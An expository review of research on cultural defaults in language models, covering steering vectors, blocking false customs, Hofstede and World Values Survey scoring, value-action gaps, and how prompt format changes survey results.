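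Khanuja and colleagues derived steering vectors from the same profiles. Two model judges compared steered replies to a prompt that named no country with unsteered replies to a prompt that included "I am from" and the country's name. They rated the steered reply as more faithful in 48% of comparisons and the unsteered reply in 24%, with ties in the rest. Khanuja and colleagues take this as evidence that models often have knowledge that a prompt fails to elicit. But for each country they had chosen the lowest steering strength that scored better on average than naming the country, which favours steering in the comparison.

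The results also varied by country. Steering won 19 of 25 comparisons for Thailand and lost three, but for Egypt it won five and lost 11. When the prompt also named Egypt, the steered replies won 13 and lost five. The Egyptian vector may contain useful information but not enough to identify the country.

### Blocking a false statement

*The Culture Within* (October 2026) tests models for cultural defaults by giving them false information about a country. Its benchmark has 9,261 scenarios based on documented customs in 75 countries. In one, a guest in Indonesia gives the host a wrapped present. The prompt can name the country and can also state the real custom (the host opens the gift later) or a false one (the host opens it immediately). Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.5 27B wrote free-form advice in response.

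When the prompt named no country, the advice matched the documented custom 22 to 26 percentage points more often for five English-speaking countries than for the other 70. Naming the country reduced this difference to between 7 and 9 points. The researchers also measured how far naming each country moved the activation at the last token before the answer. The United States moved it least in all three models, which suggests that the activation for a prompt without a country is already close to the one for a prompt that names the United States. For countries that moved it further, naming the country tended to increase the match with custom more, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. These correlations don't show that the movement causes the increase.

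The main result concerns the false customs. When the prompt named only the country, the advice matched the real custom in 58% of cases for Llama, 63% for Gemma and 75% for Qwen. Adding a false custom reduced these figures to 18%, 16% and 43%. The researchers then stopped Llama and Gemma from drawing on the false sentence while they answered. The table gives the percentage of correct advice on a sample of 400 scenarios, divided by whether the model had answered correctly when the prompt named only the country:

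| Answer from the country alone | False custom | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Visible | 25.5 | 17.6 |
| Correct | Blocked | 88.9 | 85.7 |
| Incorrect | Visible | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Incorrect | Blocked | 13.9 | 25.8 |

The researchers could not use the same block on Qwen because of its design, so they overwrote the activations for the false sentence. Qwen's rate of correct advice in the first group rose from 53.3% to 93.4%. The researchers conclude that the false sentence overrides the model's knowledge without removing it.

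Part of this result follows from the design. A perfect block recreates the prompt with only the country, and the researchers chose the first group of scenarios because the model answered that prompt correctly. The recovery therefore shows that the block works, but not that the model was using the real custom while the false one was visible.

Blocking the sentence in only four of Llama's 32 layers produced 73% of the full effect, and blocking it in six of Gemma's 48 layers produced 86%. The models took in true and false customs at the same depth, with little sign of checking them first. Attributing a false custom to a guide to local customs reduced correct advice to between 5% and 8%, while adding that the user doubted it raised the figure to between 43% and 91%.

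A cultural default differs from this situation because the prompt contains no false sentence to block. The closest comparison is with prompts that name only the country, where at least a quarter of the advice still failed to match the custom. After the researchers trained the models on reference answers, none exceeded 79% on these prompts, so some of the knowledge may be missing. But a mismatch doesn't always mean that the model lacks the knowledge. Asked how someone in Hungary should spend a free weekend, Gemma suggested thermal baths and long walks, which is reasonable advice but leaves out the documented custom of spending free time with family.

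### Information that a model has but doesn't use

A classifier can find information in activations that has little influence on the answer. *The Culture Within* tested how well activations distinguished false customs from true ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Llama scored 0.69 and Gemma 0.67, yet both usually followed the false custom. After training that included corrections of false customs, the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.94, and both models gave correct advice more than 85% of the time. Similarly, although the classifier recovered countries from statements about customs, a model may not use this information when someone asks for breakfast ideas.

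Another limitation of steering is that it can change a model's answers without showing how the model normally selects a country. If a steering vector reproduced the normal process, a weight of 1 should have almost the same effect as stating the country in the prompt. In the study by Veselovsky and colleagues, vectors made from local-language prompts worked best at a weight of 2, the highest tried, for all five countries, and even then they had much less effect than stating the country. One likely reason is that a stated country remains in the prompt, where the model can refer back to it at every layer, while the vector affects only new tokens, and only from one layer onwards.

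The researchers also made vectors from the difference between a translated question and its English version, neither of which stated a country. These vectors raised the share of local answers by only about 7 percentage points. The effect of writing in Russian is therefore not just a weaker version of the effect of saying "I live in Russia". If it were, a larger weight would have made up the difference.

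Patching gives better evidence of how a model normally works, because the model computed the copied activation itself. A further test would start with prompts that already get a local answer, such as a Turkish question about the most common drink that gets "rakı". Researchers could remove the part of the activation that lies along the Turkish vector and, as a control, separately remove an equally large part in a random direction. If the answer changed to "whiskey" only in the first case, the model probably relies on the Turkish vector to choose the local answer. If the answer stayed "rakı" in both cases, the model must have another way of reaching it.

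## Hidden defaults compared with stated values

Many researchers study culture in language models by asking for opinions instead of looking for defaults. Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, found more than 20 studies from 2023 and 2024 that gave models multiple-choice questions from two human surveys. The World Values Survey has about 250 questions on subjects such as social values and well-being. The Values Survey Module, based on the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's work, has 24 questions, mostly about work and private life. Researchers treat the answers as the model's stated values and compare them with national averages.

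The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten questions from the World Values Survey to map countries on two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with national survey data. All five models gave answers that resembled those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

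### One question and its score

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, used Hofstede's questions. One asks how important it would be, in an ideal job, to have enough time for personal or home life. The answers run from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or no importance). The average answer is one of four that make up the score for individualism:

individualism = 35 × (job security − personal time) + 35 × (job respected by family and friends − interesting work) + 6.95

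Lower numbers mean greater importance, so a model that rates personal time as more important than job security gets a higher score. Suppose a model's average answers are 1.5 for personal time, 2.0 for job security, 1.6 for interesting work and 2.5 for a respected job. Its score is 17.5 + 31.5 + 6.95, or 55.95. If its average for personal time were one point higher, at 2.5, the score would fall to 20.95.

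A model's tendency to pick low numbers for everything doesn't affect the score, because it lowers both numbers in each subtraction and cancels out.

The constant at the end is more of a problem because it depends on the most extreme models and prompts in the study. Luther and Brown chose it to put the midpoint of the scores at 50, and their individualism scores run from −4.25 to 104.25. Adding a more extreme model would shift every other model's score and change its distance to each real country. Kabir and colleagues could not find public values for the constants, so they compared rankings instead, which avoids this problem.

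Hofstede's other five dimensions use similar formulas. The distance between a model and a country is the sum of the absolute differences between their scores on all six dimensions.

### Eight models and six countries

Luther and Brown gave the questions to eight models, 50 times for each version of the system prompt. The version with no country read "You are an average person answering a survey question." The others added "from France", for example, a technique called cultural prompting. In the table, the totals add up the distances to China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States, so lower is better:

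| Model | Nearest country when none is named | Distance to it | Total, no country named | Total, each country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | United States | 52 | 1,037 | 792 |
| GPT-5 | United States | 87 | 1,174 | 1,006 |
| DeepSeek V3 | United States | 98 | 1,215 | 1,050 |
| GPT-4.1 | United States | 108 | 1,015 | 978 |
| Claude Opus 4 | United States | 114 | 1,011 | 896 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Iran | 68 | 699 | 962 |
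| GPT-4 | Iran | 89 | 710 | 668 |
| Mistral Large | Japan | 179 | 1,234 | 931 |

Naming the country brought the answers of seven of the eight models closer to the survey results. DeepSeek V3.1's total difference from the survey results fell by 24%. The paper gives 31% because it divides the change by the smaller total. Llama's total difference rose by 38%. When the prompt named France, all eight models' answers were closer to the survey results for the United States than to those for France.

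GPT-4 was farther from the United States than from any of the other five countries, although Tao and colleagues had found that it resembled English-speaking countries. The two studies may have used different versions of GPT-4, but the contrast suggests that a model's position on the map depends on the questionnaire.

A single changed answer can also shift these distances considerably. Llama's individualism score was either 6.95 or 41.95 in all seven versions of the prompt. The two values are exactly 35 apart, so Llama almost certainly gave the same answers in nearly all of its 50 runs, and the two scores differed by one step on one question. Fifty identical answers provide little more information than one. Luther and Brown describe a model as at least softly aligned with a country when the distance averages less than 20 points per dimension, or 120 in total. One unfavourable step on one question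 could move GPT-5 from 87 to 122.

The prompt with no country asks about "an average person", not about the model's own values. Many of the questions also ask about the average person, such as how often that person feels nervous. The American result may therefore show whom the models describe when the prompt names no country, which is closer to a cultural default than to a stated position. Eriksson and colleagues ran a similar test on everyday norms, comparing 90 societies instead of six.

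### Names in a survey prompt

*Prompt and Prejudice* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, places eight models on the Inglehart–Welzel map beside eight countries. When the prompt named no country, the models covered a much smaller area of the map than the countries did. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found similar clustering on Hofstede's dimensions, with the models' scores for different countries close together and near the middle of almost every scale. The country nearest to a model may therefore just be the one whose scores are closest to average.

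Naming a country often brought the models in the thesis closer to it, but unevenly, and a shorter distance did not always mean a move in the right direction. Suppose a country lies two units to the right of a model. If the model moves one unit right and one unit up, the distance falls from 2 to 1.4, although half of the movement was irrelevant. If it moves five units right, the direction is correct but the distance grows to 3. In Luther and Brown's study, naming Japan cut GPT-5's individualism score from 78 to −4 but reduced its total distance from Japan only from 255 to 253.

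The thesis also tested whether a name could replace an explicit statement of the country. Names influenced the survey answers, but less reliably than stating the country did, and the two effects were unrelated. A model that adapts well to "from India" may therefore adapt little to an Indian name.

### Why the two measures can disagree

A model can favor no religion in a survey and still suggest a Christmas tree and carols when asked to help plan a December office party. Developers have good reason to train models to be cautious about religion, but little reason to worry about party planning. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) note that survey-style questions often draw neutral or safety-aligned answers. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, adds that models show social desirability bias, a tendency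 to choose answers that make a good impression.

A model can answer that people should put their own careers first and also give the correct date of every Korean holiday. The two answers are consistent, because one is about values and the other is about facts.

Suppose researchers ask four invented models two questions in Korean, in separate conversations. One asks whether adults should put their own careers or their parents' wishes first, and the other asks for a list of public holidays:

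| | Lists American Thanksgiving | Lists Chuseok |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the career first | Individualist position, American default | Individualist position, local default |
| Puts the parents first | Family-centred position, American default | Family-centred position, local default |

A developer who relied on the survey question would look for American holidays in the output of both models in the top row, but find them in only one. The developer would also miss the American default in the bottom left corner.

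### Do stated values predict choices?

The most direct test would be to give the same models a values questionnaire and a set of questions such as LocQA's, then check whether the models with more American values also gave more American answers. The closest existing studies compare questionnaire answers with choices in everyday situations, but those choices are also about values.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3. The models completed a standard questionnaire that measures ten values, such as security, tradition and achievement. They also chose between four possible actions, each expressing a different value, in response to 3,000 real requests for advice on Reddit, with five questions per request. The correlation between the importance of each value in the questionnaire and the share of choices that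 expressed it averaged 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 Americans who did a shorter version.

With only ten values, a correlation of 0.32 is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one. Averaging over ten models barely narrows this range, because the models made almost identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. With so little variation in behaviour, the study also can't show whether differences in stated values predict differences in behaviour. The options could be partly responsible for the similarity between models. If the action that expresses power usually sounds like bad advice, all the models will avoid it whatever their stated values.

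*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) asked seven models whether they agreed with 56 values in 132 settings, each combining one of 12 countries with a topic such as work or health. The models then chose between an action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. The choice contradicted the stated view in 14% of cases for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the other five models fell between them.

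Even a match rate of over 80% would include many chance matches, because the models agreed with most of the values and usually chose the actions that expressed them. Based on the paper's figures, GPT-3.5 Turbo would match about 78% of the time even if its choices were unrelated to its stated views, compared with the 81% observed. When GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected a value, it still chose the action expressing that value about nine times out of ten, while GPT-4o did so a little under half the time.

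Some of these contradictions come from the labels. In one example about work in India, a model rejected "social power" but chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines. Many people who dislike the idea of social power would do the same if they managed a team.

Other comparisons found equally weak links. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes STONIC, a test of open models in which the median correlation between questionnaire answers and free-text responses to situations was 0.04. It also cites Kovač and colleagues, who found correlations below 0.3 between models' stated values and their behaviour in a donation task.

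If questionnaire answers predict so little about a model's choices that involve values, they are unlikely to predict which country's emergency number it will give. This is an inference, since none of these studies measured factual defaults. A direct test would need many models, because with 20, only a correlation above about 0.44 would be statistically significant, and models from the same family are too similar to count as fully separate cases.

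### How format changes the answers

Kabir and colleagues asked the World Values Survey's ten map questions in four ways. For example, they told GPT-4o to answer as a 52-year-old married man from Berlin and rate the importance of God in his life. On a scale where 10 meant "very important", it answered 6. When they reversed the scale so that 10 meant "not at all important", it answered 8, equivalent to 3 on the original scale. When they replaced the scale with a statement and told the model to take a clear stance, it answered that spirituality was not a universal necessity. When they let it answer freely, it responded that the importance of God was subjective.

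They scored each answer against the survey's answer for the country, with partial credit for near misses:

score = 1 − |model's answer − national answer| / (number of options − 1)

If the national answer were 3, the original reply of 6 would score 1 − 3/9, or 0.67, and the reply on the reversed scale would score 1. The score for this question would depend on which end of the scale came first.

Kabir and colleagues conclude that models match national values better when they can answer freely, but their results are more mixed. With English prompts, across five models and three countries, free answers averaged 70% with partial credit, compared with 67% for the original multiple-choice format. When only exact matches counted, the multiple-choice format scored higher, 43% to 40%. The scores for Bengali prompts seem to contain a copying error, since for every model, three of the four columns repeat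 the English scores, shifted by one column.

Open-ended answers are also harder to score. The researchers set aside replies that they judged to take no clear position, such as one that left abortion to "the individual woman, in consultation with her doctor and loved ones". Yet that reply takes a position that many opponents of abortion would reject.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell compared the effect of format with the differences between countries. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, about a third of the distance between two neighbouring answers. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number, often changed a model's answers by more than that.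 Changing only the format could therefore move a model from one country's position to another's.

Khan and colleagues also repeated an experiment on whether GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. When the scale had no neutral option, the model favoured some of the 11 countries. When they added "No preference", it chose that every time. They conclude that the format had largely produced the preference. But GPT-4o may have a slight preference that it expresses only when it has to choose, and the neutral answers can't rule this out. Similarly, a model that gives a neutral answer about religion may still default to a Christmas party.

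### Do perturbation tests have the same problem?

Tests that change a cultural detail can be just as sensitive to format. Khan and colleagues had models compare 600 pairs of cover letters that differed in the values they expressed, such as individualism or collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating had an effect of 0.77 on the preference between letters with long-term and short-term outlooks, but only 0.015 for letters that differed in their attitude to hierarchy. Format can also affect factual defaults. When researchers told models to give only one answer, American rules became much more common in English replies.

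Unlike a single survey score, matched prompts partly control for a model's response biases. For example, a tendency to pick the first option affects the versions with and without the cultural cue, so much of it cancels out when researchers compare them. Placebo perturbations add a further check. A neutral prompt used alone has neither protection, so it needs several wordings, as a survey does.

Survey results are also more dependable when they compare models. Didenko and colleagues tested 20 models on scenarios with two defensible options. Changing the topic, the model's role, the language or the randomness of the output moved scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the models' ranking stayed broadly the same. The claim that one model gives more secular answers than another is therefore safer than the claim that either model's answers resemble Denmark's.

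Huang and colleagues found that rewording the prompt changed the results by 9.3% for the questionnaire and 2.5% for the scenarios. Random changes had more chance to average out in the scenario test, which has 15,000 items, than in the questionnaire, which has 40. A fair comparison of how much rewording affects each test would use the same number of items in both.

### What surveys can add

Surveys cover subjects on which models give advice but no factual test exists, such as divorce and abortion. No view of either is correct in the way that an emergency number for Spain can be. Surveys also show what people in a country report, which can correct a researcher's assumptions as well as a model's.

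Japan, for example, scored 4.07 for individualism on a five-point scale, higher than the United States at 3.52, on the survey questions that Jeripity Venkata used to judge advice from three recent models. The models' advice to users in Japan was on average 0.43 points less individualist than Japanese survey answers, while their advice to users in Nigeria was 1.85 points more individualist than Nigerian answers. Without the survey, a researcher might have praised the models for giving Japanese users family-centred advice.

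The same study shows why one overall score for individualism can mislead. Advice about a woman's career after marriage was 1.85 points more individualist than the survey responses, but advice about challenging a manager was 0.26 points less individualist.

A human baseline is less useful when people and models answer different questions. Jeripity Venkata compared advice about arranged marriage with survey answers about divorce, even though some people who accept divorce also accept arranged marriages. Luther and Brown compared models' answers about "the average person" with people's answers about themselves.

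Researchers can turn a survey question into a set of matched prompts to look for a default while still comparing the model's answers with people's survey answers. They could ask how acceptable divorce is without naming a country, then repeat the question for Japan, Nigeria and the United States, in several formats. They could also prompt the model with a request for advice from someone considering divorce, again without naming a country, to test whether the same default appears when the model is helping a user.
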